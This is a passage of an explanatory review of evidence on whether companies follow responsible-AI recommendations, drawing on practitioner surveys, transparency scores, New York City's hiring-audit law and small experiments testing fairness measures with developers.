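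Practitioners' opinions are still some evidence. A developer who has tried six fairness techniques probably knows better than an outsider which ones are unworkable. Practitioners' testimony is most useful about events close to them, such as whether a check led the team to change a design, and much less useful about what later happened to patients or borrowers.

### Why teams skip measures or go through the motions

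Practitioners see directly why a recommended measure was never adopted, or was adopted in name only. They have little reason to invent an admission that their own documentation is a formality, but they have a reason to blame others, so their complaints about managers warrant more caution than admissions about their own work.

The most common complaints concern time, money and staff. More than 120 of the 161 papers in the review mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other development work. Practitioners say they have to fit fairness evaluations into schedules that product teams have already set, which leaves time only for superficial checks. Leaders often push back when a measure would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups have an even harder time, because many are struggling to survive and have no dedicated staff. The count of papers measures how often researchers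 hear a complaint rather than how many companies have the problem, but so many people in such different jobs probably didn't make it up.

Training could help with the lack of expertise, but it may not be enough. Nichol, Sankar and colleagues (2023), in *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics*, studied the views of people who develop predictive models for health care. They concluded that developers would need substantial education to regulate themselves, and that self-regulation would face serious challenges if harms come from the business environment. For example, a developer who has learned to spot a bad proxy label may be unable to replace it if their employer won't pay for a better one.

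More than 100 papers report that guidance and tools are too abstract for daily work. Companies struggle to apply a principle such as transparency to a particular decision about data or code, and practitioners have noticed a shortage of tools for the early stages of development. Madaio, Chen and colleagues point out in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that resources meant for every project can lack the detail that any one project needs. Only 19 of the 161 papers proposed something for a particular application, industry or stage of development.

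Practitioners sometimes have good reason to skip a measure. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 practitioners who check systems based on large language models for stereotyping and similar harms. Researchers have published many datasets and tools for this purpose, but no more than two of the 12 used the same one. All 12 had rejected at least one because they doubted its quality or relevance. One practitioner examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many examples merely contained words about gender. Half were uncomfortable using any public test, because the answers may have been in a model's training data.

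Some of the practitioners also gave low priority to measuring a harm if they could not already see how to fix it. This saves time, but it means nobody collects the evidence that might persuade a company to look for a solution. Harvey and colleagues had a low response rate and warn that their interviews can't show how common these problems are.

Unclear goals can make later measures useless. A practitioner who wants to test a lending model for fairness must first turn a general worry into a precise question, such as whether the model wrongly refuses more applicants from one group than another. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* cites several earlier studies in which practitioners found this step difficult.

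Ryseff, De Bruhl and Newberry found similar confusion about the purpose of whole projects when they interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers for the research organisation RAND. In *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), they identified this confusion as the most common cause of failure. For example, a manager might ask for a model to set a product's price and get one that maximises units sold, when the company wanted to maximise profit.

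This is good evidence that goal clarification matters to companies, though engineers may notice their managers' mistakes more readily than their own. It is weak evidence that goal clarification protects the public, because a cancelled project wastes money without harming customers. A team can also be clear about a harmful goal. The algorithm that selected patients by their spending would probably have counted as a success by RAND's standard, since it did the job its developers had set and health systems used it.

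Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people involved with AI systems for combating human trafficking and asked how they dealt with ethical concerns. Most were strongly committed to the cause, so not caring enough is a less convincing explanation for skipped measures here than in the findings above.

Some concerns did change a system. One team considered photographing workers so that its screening tool could distinguish people with similar names. Frontline staff liked the idea, but the team left the photographs out because it decided they could put workers at risk. One developer wanted to spend time with the community that a tool would affect, but had a fellowship that provided neither the money nor the contacts, and never finished the prototype. Another believed that ethics was a matter for whoever used the technology. An investigator who gathered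 intelligence online carried out audits and checks for bias, but these tested whether the data were reliable, not whether it was right to collect them.

Good intentions were not enough, because people's jobs shaped which harms they noticed and what they could do about them. Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on what people told them and did not interview trafficking survivors, so they can't say whether leaving out the photographs kept any worker safe. They can show that a team weighed a possible harm and changed its design as a result, which is an important step toward preventing harm that a survey of adoption would miss.

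Practitioners say that regulation is one of the few arguments that reliably gets them more support. Deng and colleagues found that companies often write policies and hire staff before an expected law is passed. The reviewers also warn that this response can be symbolic, since a company that must produce an impact assessment can do so and then launch the system exactly as planned. They suggest that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. This would be harder to fake than a completed form, although a company could still cite a change it had already planned.

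## How company practice compares with published recommendations

A company can appear to fall short of a recommendation for three reasons. Suppose published guidance recommends that the hospital network test its patient-ranking model separately on each ethnic group, and an outsider finds no results. The network may never have tested the model. It may have tested it for a different purpose, such as checking that the ranking suits its largest insurer. Or it may have run the recommended test and kept the results private. Patients are unprotected in the first case, perhaps partly protected in the second and possibly well protected in the third, but an outsider may be unable to tell which case applies.

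### What guidance expects from involving people

Stakeholder involvement is the best-studied measure that companies carry out for their own purposes. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) first identified the goals that guidance sets for involvement, then examined whether companies' existing practices could achieve them.

The researchers collected 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, the World Health Organization, Amnesty International and NIST. They left out guidance from companies because they wanted to compare commercial practice with the aims of bodies outside the private sector. They then searched the documents for words such as "participation" and "affected", and sorted the reasons they found into five expected benefits.

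Most of the 29 organisations mentioned three benefits of involvement. It should shift power towards the people whose lives a system will change, so that they help decide what developers build and for whom. It should also teach developers about the setting in which people will use the system, and help them foresee risks. About half of the organisations mentioned two benefits for the wider public, who should come to understand AI better and trust it to the right degree, and who should be able to scrutinise systems before and after release.

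### Whom companies involve, and why

Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 AI practitioners to find out what companies do, and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each. Most of the survey questions were about one system the practitioner had worked on, which makes the answers more useful than general statements about what a good team should do.

Practitioners mostly gave commercial reasons for involving people. Some 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs, 48% wanted to make the system easier to use, and 41% wanted a better fit with customers' expectations. Only 14% wanted to increase public trust, and 11% wanted to give agency to the people their system would affect. Legal requirements were a reason for 28%, who on average ranked them second in importance.

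Practitioners involved typical users in 58% of the projects and experts in the relevant field in 23%. Only 4% of practitioners involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. Only 11% involved people who would be affected without using the system, although 32% said there were such people.

Unlike these percentages, the study's statistical appendix shows how often teams left out a group they knew their system would affect. Of the 37 practitioners who said their system affected the public, three had involved the public. Of the 42 who said their system affected people who would not use it, six had involved those people.

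Kallina and colleagues also conclude that expecting to affect a group made no difference to whether a team involved it, but the evidence for this is weaker. Teams involved the public in 3 of the 37 projects that affected it (8%) and in 2 of the other 93 (2%). The difference was not statistically significant, but with only five cases, the test could easily have missed a real difference. It is safer to conclude that teams rarely involved the public in both sets of projects.

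Companies also tended to involve outsiders late. The most common methods were showing people a prototype (42%) and testing how easily they could use the system (41%). Eight of the ten interviewees said that most involvement happened in the later stages. None described choosing a system's objective with its users or other people it would affect. In nearly every case, managers at the company or at a client had set the objective, and only three interviewees used outsiders' views to check whether it was worth pursuing.

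The hospital network could follow this pattern and never discover that spending is a bad proxy label. It would have decided to predict spending before nurses saw a prototype of the patient list. The nurses could ask for clearer columns or a faster search, and the network could truthfully report that it had consulted them.

Kallina and colleagues compared their findings with each of the five benefits and estimated how much current practice contributes to it.

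| Expected benefit | Organisations that mention it (of 29) | What companies do | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift power towards people the system affects | 26 | Ask people to assess a system whose purpose managers have already chosen | Very low |
| Understand the setting | 26 | Study users and customers, but seldom anyone else | Medium, for a limited group |
| Foresee risks | 22 | Look mainly for legal, financial and reputational risks | Medium, for a limited group |
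| Increase public understanding and trust | 16 | Rarely involve the public or aim to increase its trust | Very low |
| Allow public scrutiny | 15 | Bring in outside experts mainly to comply with rules | Low, for a limited group |

The last column contains the researchers' judgments, since they did not measure whether any project understood its setting better or harmed fewer people.

They attribute the pattern to commercial incentives. Eight of the ten interviewees said what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their organisation's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, but said management cared only about whether bad press would hurt the company's numbers.

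Involvement can still be useful when the motive is commercial. A company that tests a symptom checker with patients to increase sales may discover that they misread its advice. The users are also the people at risk, so the company has a business reason to learn about the danger. The incentive is weaker when a hospital pays for a system, a nurse uses it and a patient suffers from its mistakes. This arrangement may be common, because about two-thirds of the systems in the survey were for internal use, either by a client or by the practitioner's own employer.

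Kallina and colleagues suggest using the law to change these incentives. For example, a mandatory impact assessment at the start of a project could require the developer to explain how it had agreed the system's objective with the people it would affect. Their data suggest that such a rule would have to specify whom to involve. Practitioners in regulated industries were twice as likely as others to involve their legal team (59% against 29%) and far more likely to bring in an outside party to assess risks (17% against 2%), but no more likely to involve the public (3% against 5%). This pattern is what one would expect if companies did little more than the rules required, though other differences between industries may explain part of it.

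### How far the survey can be trusted

The survey can't show how common these practices are across the industry. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the rest through their own online networks. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers filtered for related skills such as coding and then asked people about their AI experience. Of the participants, 82% were men, 84% lived in Europe, and a quarter had worked on AI systems for less than a year. Even if the sample had been random, a result of five people out of 130 would be compatible with a true figure of about 2% to 9%.

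The survey may overstate or understate how much companies involve stakeholders. Kallina and colleagues point out that their recruitment materials mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who care about it. If so, ordinary companies may do even less than the survey found. But a junior developer may not know that a manager met a patients' group six months before the developer joined. The survey would then miss some involvement, especially at the early stages, where it appears to be rarest.

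The ten interviewees can't represent an industry either, but their accounts show why a company might consult people throughout a project without letting them change its purpose. Experiments are needed to test whether public input would have improved the model.

### What developers of large models disclose

Surveys can reveal a company's unpublished work, while outsiders who score companies usually have to rely on public documents. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Foundation models are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers can adapt to many uses. The questions cover the data and computing power used to build a model, its tests and safeguards, and what happens after release.

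*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on transparency. They averaged just under 41 points out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. Secrecy about use and effects matters most for unintended harm, because outsiders can't easily tell who relies on a model or what goes wrong when they do.

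Companies disclosed more about testing, but often not enough for others to repeat it. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can get a high score without being able to answer new ones, so readers can't tell how much a published score means.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. Much of the fall may come from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, replaced many questions, and made several others harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's web page for the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A company could therefore lose points without disclosing any less. Some companies did become more secretive, though. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon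 emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

The earlier improvement is just as hard to interpret. In 2023 the researchers used only what companies had already published, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. Each company then revealed new information on about 17 of the 100 questions, on average. Openness did improve, but a company could earn the points just by describing what it already did. On most questions, the index also gives as much credit for disclosing a poor practice as for disclosing a good one.

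Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports that transparency fell in 2025, but it appears to rely on the same index, so it is not independent evidence of the decline. It adds that developers of the most advanced models rarely publish results on responsible-AI tests.

Fuller disclosure might not protect people. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 people from law, regulation and civil society and showed them completed examples of documents such as model cards. Many valued the documents but feared that companies would write them for their most admirable systems instead of their riskiest ones. They also worried that companies would use documentation to shift responsibility for safe use onto users. These are informed worries rather than observations of harm, but a company that did either of these things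 could follow a recommendation to document its models while defeating the recommendation's purpose.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, report the models' limits and do research on bias and privacy. The White House created no way to monitor whether they kept these promises.

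In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in material that the companies had published by the end of 2024. The companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

A zero on a question means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company that scored zero could still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. The lowest average, 17%, was for protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores it reports. Eleven companies scored zero. Some may have had poor security, but others may have said nothing because a detailed description of their defences would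 help a thief.

High scores can also be misleading. The average score for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no such models got the points automatically. The average was 84% among the eight companies that did make them. All 16 companies got a point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps them advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red teaming that covered every type of risk listed in the commitments. Only Google and Inflection had shown that they gave their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority.

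The wording of some commitments also made them hard to score. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question, and they agreed on 76% before discussing the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to vague promises, such as a general commitment to "protecting children". Such wording can also leave a company unsure what it has promised.

The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments.

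How well a company appears to follow recommendations depends heavily on which list is used. IBM came first by a wide margin in the 2025 transparency index but scored only 53% on the White House commitments. OpenAI led on the commitments but was in the index's middle group, which averaged 36 points. Both results could be right, since the two projects assessed different practices at different times. But a hospital choosing a supplier shouldn't treat either score as a general measure of responsibility, and still less as an estimate of how many people the supplier's models harm.

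### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Each year, an independent auditor must compare the tool's results by sex and race. The employer must publish the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, according to its *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

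For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, about five months after enforcement began. They found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). The researchers explain why the missing audits do not show that the other 95% broke the law.

The main difficulty is that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would have to audit it. If 360 of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, the 18 published audits would be 5% of those required, but if only 30 did, they would be 60%. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider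 who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

Researchers list seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice. An employer may not use an automated tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have completed an audit but decided not to publish it, posted the audit where applicants are unlikely to look, or sent its notices by email. Only some of these would leave applicants without the audit the law was meant to give them.

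Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad audit private. The researchers put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit might give the plaintiffs their evidence. This makes it hard to interpret the finding that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Suppose 100 employers carry out audits and 60 pass this threshold. If 20 of those that pass publish their results but only one of those that fail does, the pass rate among published audits will be 95%, compared with a true rate of 60%.

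*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 public audits from July 2023 to early November 2024, more than earlier research had found, and described how hard they were to locate. The city keeps no central collection, so even a diligent search may miss some. The researchers also had no list of the employers that should have published an audit, so 116 could represent good or very poor compliance.

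In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These were only potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate. But they suggest that the city's low count resulted more from how it inspected than from how employers behaved.

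The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, which the website 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. An employer that disclosed nothing could therefore be safer from punishment than one that published a flawed audit. The city agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to the consultants Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In November 2026 another law firm, WilmerHale, warned clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general. More inspections could reveal whether employers that posted no audit had skipped it or only kept it private.

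Even perfect compliance might not help applicants much. The law requires an audit but doesn't forbid an employer from using a tool that fails one. It relies partly on employers to choose fairer tools because the results will be public, and partly on applicants to read the notices and avoid unfair employers. But job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account of its study with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute.

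### Low adoption and effectiveness

The share of companies that follow a recommendation is not evidence of whether it works. Few American drivers wore seat belts in the early 1980s, although belts protected those who did, and doctors bled their patients for centuries with little benefit and much harm. Of the 37 teams in the survey that knew they would affect the public, 34 did not involve it. That figure doesn't show whether they skipped a useless exercise or skipped a valuable one because it took time and money and mainly benefited people who weren't their customers.

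Low adoption limits how much harm a recommendation can prevent. Suppose that every project would cause the same amount of harm without public consultation, and that consultation halves it. If 8% of teams consult the public, as in the survey, total harm falls by 4%. Doubling the measure's effectiveness, so that it removed all of the harm from those teams' projects, would bring the reduction to only 8%. If half of all teams used the original version, the reduction would be 25%, assuming that reluctant teams consulted the public as well as the volunteers do.

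When companies don't publish the results of bias tests, buyers can't compare products, regulators can't easily find the companies that skipped the test, and researchers can't compare what happened to people with and without it. A missing report doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because a test that a company runs and acts on can protect people even if the results stay private. In New York, outsiders don't know which employers use automated tools or how most of those tools treat different groups. *Null Compliance* therefore concluded that nobody could tell whether the law was reducing discrimination in hiring or increasing it.

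## Experiments with the people who build AI systems

Researchers who can't see inside companies can test a measure by giving it to randomly chosen developers and withholding it from the rest. They have done this with representative data, reminders about bias, a code of ethics, datasheets (standard forms that describe a dataset) and warnings inside modelling software. The main studies of impact assessments and checklists had no comparison group.

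None of these researchers tracked a system after deployment to see whether it harmed fewer people. The table shows how far each study traced the steps from adopting a measure to reducing harm.

| Measure | Who took part | What the researchers recorded | Last link reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative data, a reminder or technical guidance | About 400 engineers, mostly students | Errors in their models' predictions | A changed model |
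| A warning and a fairness chart in modelling software | 34 people without expertise | Personal attributes used, and the gap between groups | A changed model |
| Impact assessments at a streaming company | Teams responsible for 107 systems | Harms and remedies the teams described | A changed system, by the researchers' own account |
| Code of ethics | 168 students and professionals | What they said they would do | A stated decision |
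| Datasheet | 23 engineers | Whether they mentioned an ethical problem | Use of the measure |
| Impact assessment template | 15 research interns | Their opinions of the template | Use of the measure |
| Fairness checklist | 48 practitioners | Their advice on its design | None |

### One task for 400 engineers

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest of these experiments, which took place in 2019 and investigated whether biased predictions come mainly from the people who write the software or from the data they work with. About 80% of the roughly 400 engineers were taking a university machine learning course and had just over a year of work experience on average. The rest were freelancers with nearly four years' experience. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) planned to include 200 hired developers when they registered the trial, but the final sample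 had only 60.

Every engineer built a model to predict people's maths scores from the kind of personal details found on a job application. The engineers then applied their models to 20,000 new people, producing 8.2 million predictions. These people had taken the OECD's international test of adult skills, so the researchers could compare each prediction with a real score.

The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. The control group received training data that left people out in a way that was biased against women. For example, if an employer has tested men from every department but only women in junior clerical jobs, a model trained on its records may learn that women are bad at maths, because the women who are good at it are missing. The second group received representative data. The third received the control group's skewed data and a plain reminder that it might be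 biased. The fourth received the skewed data, the reminder, and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for a skewed sample.

The researchers also varied the rewards within each group. Students, for example, faced different pass marks and could earn different amounts of extra credit. Finally, they gave the models pairs of applicants identical except for sex, to see whether sex alone changed the predicted score.

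The skewed data caused most of the bias, and engineers with representative data built less biased models. The researchers' short published summary describes how the four groups differed but leaves the effect sizes to a longer manuscript, so its readers can't tell whether representative data removed nearly all the bias or only a modest part of it.

### Better data and harder work

About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour, and the rest came from the data themselves. Engineers with representative data spent more hours on their models and responded more strongly to the rewards. Cowgill and colleagues explain that an hour's work improves a model more when the data are good, so engineers have more reason to work longer.

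This split is less certain than the overall effect, because the researchers could randomly assign data and rewards but not the hours each engineer worked. Still, it suggests that experiments that retrain a fixed algorithm on different data, with no engineer involved, will underestimate the benefit of good data. It also suggests that a manager can't easily make up for poor data by offering the team a bonus.

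Representative data was easier to get and more useful in the experiment than it would be in many real projects. The OECD had already tested a representative sample, and the engineers were predicting the outcome that mattered, a maths score. Representative data would not help the hospital network if its model predicted spending instead of need.

### Why a reminder improved accuracy but not bias

The reminder made models more accurate, mainly by making their errors less scattered, but did little to reduce bias. Suppose an applicant's true score is 60, and three engineers' models predict 40, 50 and 60. The predictions are 10 points too low on average. If a reminder makes the engineers more careful, the predictions might become 48, 50 and 52. The average squared error, a common measure of accuracy, would fall by 38%. But the predictions would still be 10 points too low on average, so an employer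 that used these models would continue to underrate the applicant.

A company that measured only overall accuracy would probably call the reminder a success. The trial's registration listed accuracy as the main outcome, and only the further analysis showed that the improvement had little to do with bias.

Technical guidance reduced bias among engineers who understood it, but most didn't follow it, and the group's models were worse overall than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had warned in their registration that programmers might misunderstand the new techniques, ignore them or apply them incorrectly.

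The success of the engineers who understood the guidance doesn't establish that the guidance helped them. The researchers randomly chose who received it, but not who understood it, and engineers who grasp a statistical method quickly may build better models anyway. A fair comparison includes everyone who received the guidance and everyone who received only the reminder, and it shows that the guidance made things worse. The method may well work, but giving it to engineers and leaving them to apply it was not effective.

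Ordinary companies might get even less from the guidance. The engineers in the trial earned grades or bonuses for accuracy on a representative population, so correcting the skew was in their interest. Companies often test a model on data from the same source as its training data. If women with high scores are missing from both sets, a model that underrates women will look accurate, and an engineer who corrects the problem may appear to have made the model worse.

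### Whether diverse teams write fairer code

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, engineers from ethnic minorities, or engineers who showed little bias on a psychological test wrote less biased code. The test measures how readily people associate careers with men. A headline on the technology site VentureBeat, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, contradicts this result.

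The absence of a difference is more convincing for women than for Black or Latino engineers. Women made up 29% of the engineers, or more than 100 people. Only about 5% were Black or Latino, or around 20 people spread over four groups, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference between them and their colleagues.

The researchers did find that engineers of the same sex tended to make similar mistakes, which matters when a company combines several models. If two models are each typically wrong by 10 points and their errors are unrelated, averaging their predictions cuts the typical error to about 7. Averaging doesn't reduce the error if the two models always make the same mistakes. Combining a man's model with a woman's therefore improved accuracy more than combining two men's.

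This supports mixed teams for a different reason than the usual claim that some people are better at spotting bias. However, the evidence comes from averaging finished models on a computer. A real team has to agree on a single model, and a junior member who sees the problem differently may be overruled. Averaging also wouldn't help with a mistake that everyone makes because they all have the same skewed data.

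### A warning at the moment of choice

Some later experiments with developers were much smaller and tested more specific measures. In *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026) tested warnings on people with no expertise in AI, who can now build models by ticking boxes in simple software. They recruited 48 people online and gave them ten minutes to build the best model they could for predicting whether a US lender would approve a mortgage.

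Half of the participants saw only how well their model performed. The others also saw a warning, which they could ignore, whenever they ticked race, gender or ethnicity as something the model should use. After training the model, these participants also saw a chart comparing its results across groups.

The researchers excluded 14 people who failed attention checks or didn't follow instructions, which left 17 in each group. Participants who saw the warning used an average of 1.12 of the three personal attributes, compared with 2.35 among those who didn't. The researchers also calculated how much the model's approval rate differed between groups of applicants, counting only applicants whom lenders had actually approved. The largest gap averaged 14.2 percentage points without the warning and chart, and 4.7 points with them. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance, even with so few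 people.

The tasks were very different, which may explain why this warning worked when the reminder in the earlier trial failed. An engineer with a skewed sample has to work out who is missing and then apply an unfamiliar statistical method, whereas a person who has just ticked "race" only has to untick it. Warnings plausibly work when they arrive at the moment of a decision and the remedy is obvious, but nobody has tested the two kinds of warning side by side.

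The effect is likely to be smaller in practice. Small trials produce clear results only when the measured effect is large, so those with clear results tend to overestimate it. The participants also had no manager, no customer and no existing model to defend. Everyone in the second group got both the warning and the chart, so the trial can't separate their effects.

The smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean fairer lending either. The metric treats past approvals as the correct answers, so it leaves out creditworthy people whom lenders wrongly refused. If a bank once turned away half of the good applicants from one neighbourhood, a model could classify the other half perfectly and score well. Li and Toxtli-Hernández also found that participants who saw the warning rated their own models slightly less acceptable for real loans (3.05 against 3.60 on a seven-point scale). Some doubt seems reasonable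 for models built in ten minutes, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Codes of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body that says its code should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. The researchers asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company and choose what they would do in 11 situations. One involved taking source code home to finish a job, and another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars look cleaner during emissions tests.

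About half of the participants read a short version of the code and had a link to the full one. The rest learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in any of the 11 situations, among either students or professionals. Excluding students who hadn't opened the full code or spent time on the company's page did not change the result.

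The trial can rule out a large effect but not a modest one. With about 50 professionals in each group, a difference of nearly 20 percentage points in how many chose a given answer could be due to chance. In one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of the others. Even that difference was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the greater chance of a false positive when testing 11 situations.

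The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general statement about ethics. A code might do more at a company that never mentions ethics. The situations covered ordinary software, and participants only said what they would do, without facing any consequences. In a real job, refusing to build the emissions software might get them fired.

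One incidental finding was more encouraging. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would build software to cheat a test, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that stories about notorious failures may influence developers more than principles do. But they didn't randomly choose who knew the story, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics. Telling the story to a randomly chosen half of a class would be a cheap way to test its effect.

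### Whether datasheets help engineers notice problems

A datasheet is meant to work earlier than a code, by helping people notice that there is a decision to make. Boyd (2020) tested this for the dissertation *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*. Boyd asked 23 engineers and students to plan a face recognition system that would help a chain of jewellery shops identify thieves and suspicious behaviour. They received 171 photographs and spent about 25 minutes thinking aloud as they worked. Boyd randomly chose 11 of them to also receive a datasheet, which disclosed that the photographs were mostly of white men and that the people in them might not have agreed to their use.

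Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. Even if the datasheet had no effect, random assignment would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time. A trial would need about 42 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

Other details suggest the datasheet had a real effect. Ten of the 11 engineers given the datasheet opened it without encouragement, and the one who didn't was the only one of the 11 who never raised a problem. Four first raised a problem while reading it, although several complained about its length. But Boyd alone decided which remarks counted as noticing a problem, and could see from the screen recordings who had a datasheet. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd,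 when engineers in both groups may have been unusually alert to race and policing.

Asking engineers directly about ethical issues worked almost as well as giving them a datasheet. After the task, Boyd asked the engineers about their plans and then whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. By the end, all 12 engineers without a datasheet had named at least one. People may answer a direct question just to be helpful, but a manager can ask one in a minute, much less time than it takes to write a good datasheet.

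### From a noticed problem to a changed system

The engineers noticed the problem but disagreed about how to solve it. Several wanted to change the mix of faces in the data. Some wanted it to match the shops' customers, others wanted it to match the US population, and others wanted an equal number from each group. One suggested matching the criminal population. Two wanted the system to be equally accurate for everyone. Two considered darkening the photographs of light-skinned people, although one of them had second thoughts because facial features differ too. A team that did this might report that it had found and fixed a bias problem, and still release a system that misidentified Black shoppers.

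Many of the engineers worried about privacy, but only two considered doing anything specific about it. Four suggested replacing the dataset entirely. All four had a datasheet, which may have given them the confidence to reject the data. Boyd had too few decisions to compare the two groups properly.

Impact assessments are meant to go further by asking people to plan a response. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024) designed an impact assessment template with help from 25 industry researchers and 16 specialists. They then gave it to 15 research interns at a large US technology company for a week. The interns spent between 25 minutes and two and a half hours on it.

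On a five-point scale, the interns rated the template 4.07 on average for helping them identify negative effects, but 3.67 for helping them prepare a response. One intern had assumed that a tool for blind people could do no harm, but thought of several unintended consequences while filling in the template and planned to change the design. The template is meant to prompt such changes, but this was only one person's plan. Eight of the 15 interns didn't agree that they would use the template again, mostly because it was too long or didn't suit their field.

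The study had no comparison group, so the interns might have done as well with a blank page and an hour to think. They may also have been polite about the template because established researchers had asked them to try it. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan suggest that future researchers compare impact statements written with and without the template. That would show whether the template helps people write better statements, but not whether it helps them build safer systems.

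In a much larger study, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) analysed 107 impact assessments completed at an audio-streaming company and interviewed eight people involved. Teams completed the assessments with help from a trained colleague, answering more than two dozen questions about systems such as those that recommend music or detect fraud.

The teams identified specific ways their systems could harm people. One system automatically produced collections of an artist's work only if the artist had released enough tracks, so newer musicians could miss out on listeners and income. Errors in another kind of system could wrongly end a customer's subscription. Identifying specific harms like these is more useful than making a general promise to be fair, because a team can count the musicians or customers affected.

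According to Ashar and colleagues, the assessments led to better recommendations and search, less use of personal data, and extra safety mechanisms. This is some of the best evidence that an impact assessment can change real products, but the researchers took part in the programme they were judging. They don't report how many of the 107 assessments led to a change, and their list of remedies mixes those that teams carried out with those only planned or suggested. Some of the improvements might have happened anyway, since a company has its own reasons to want better search results.

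The study's findings about what stopped teams from acting are more convincing, because they are less flattering to the company. Teams said they lacked the time and engineers to run the tests the guidance called for, and they struggled to prioritize problems they had found themselves over other commitments. They often had no threshold for deciding when a gap was big enough to fix. Some problems began in another team's system, which they had little power to change. A rule that gave teams time to deal with the problems they found might remove most of these obstacles, but a better questionnaire would not.

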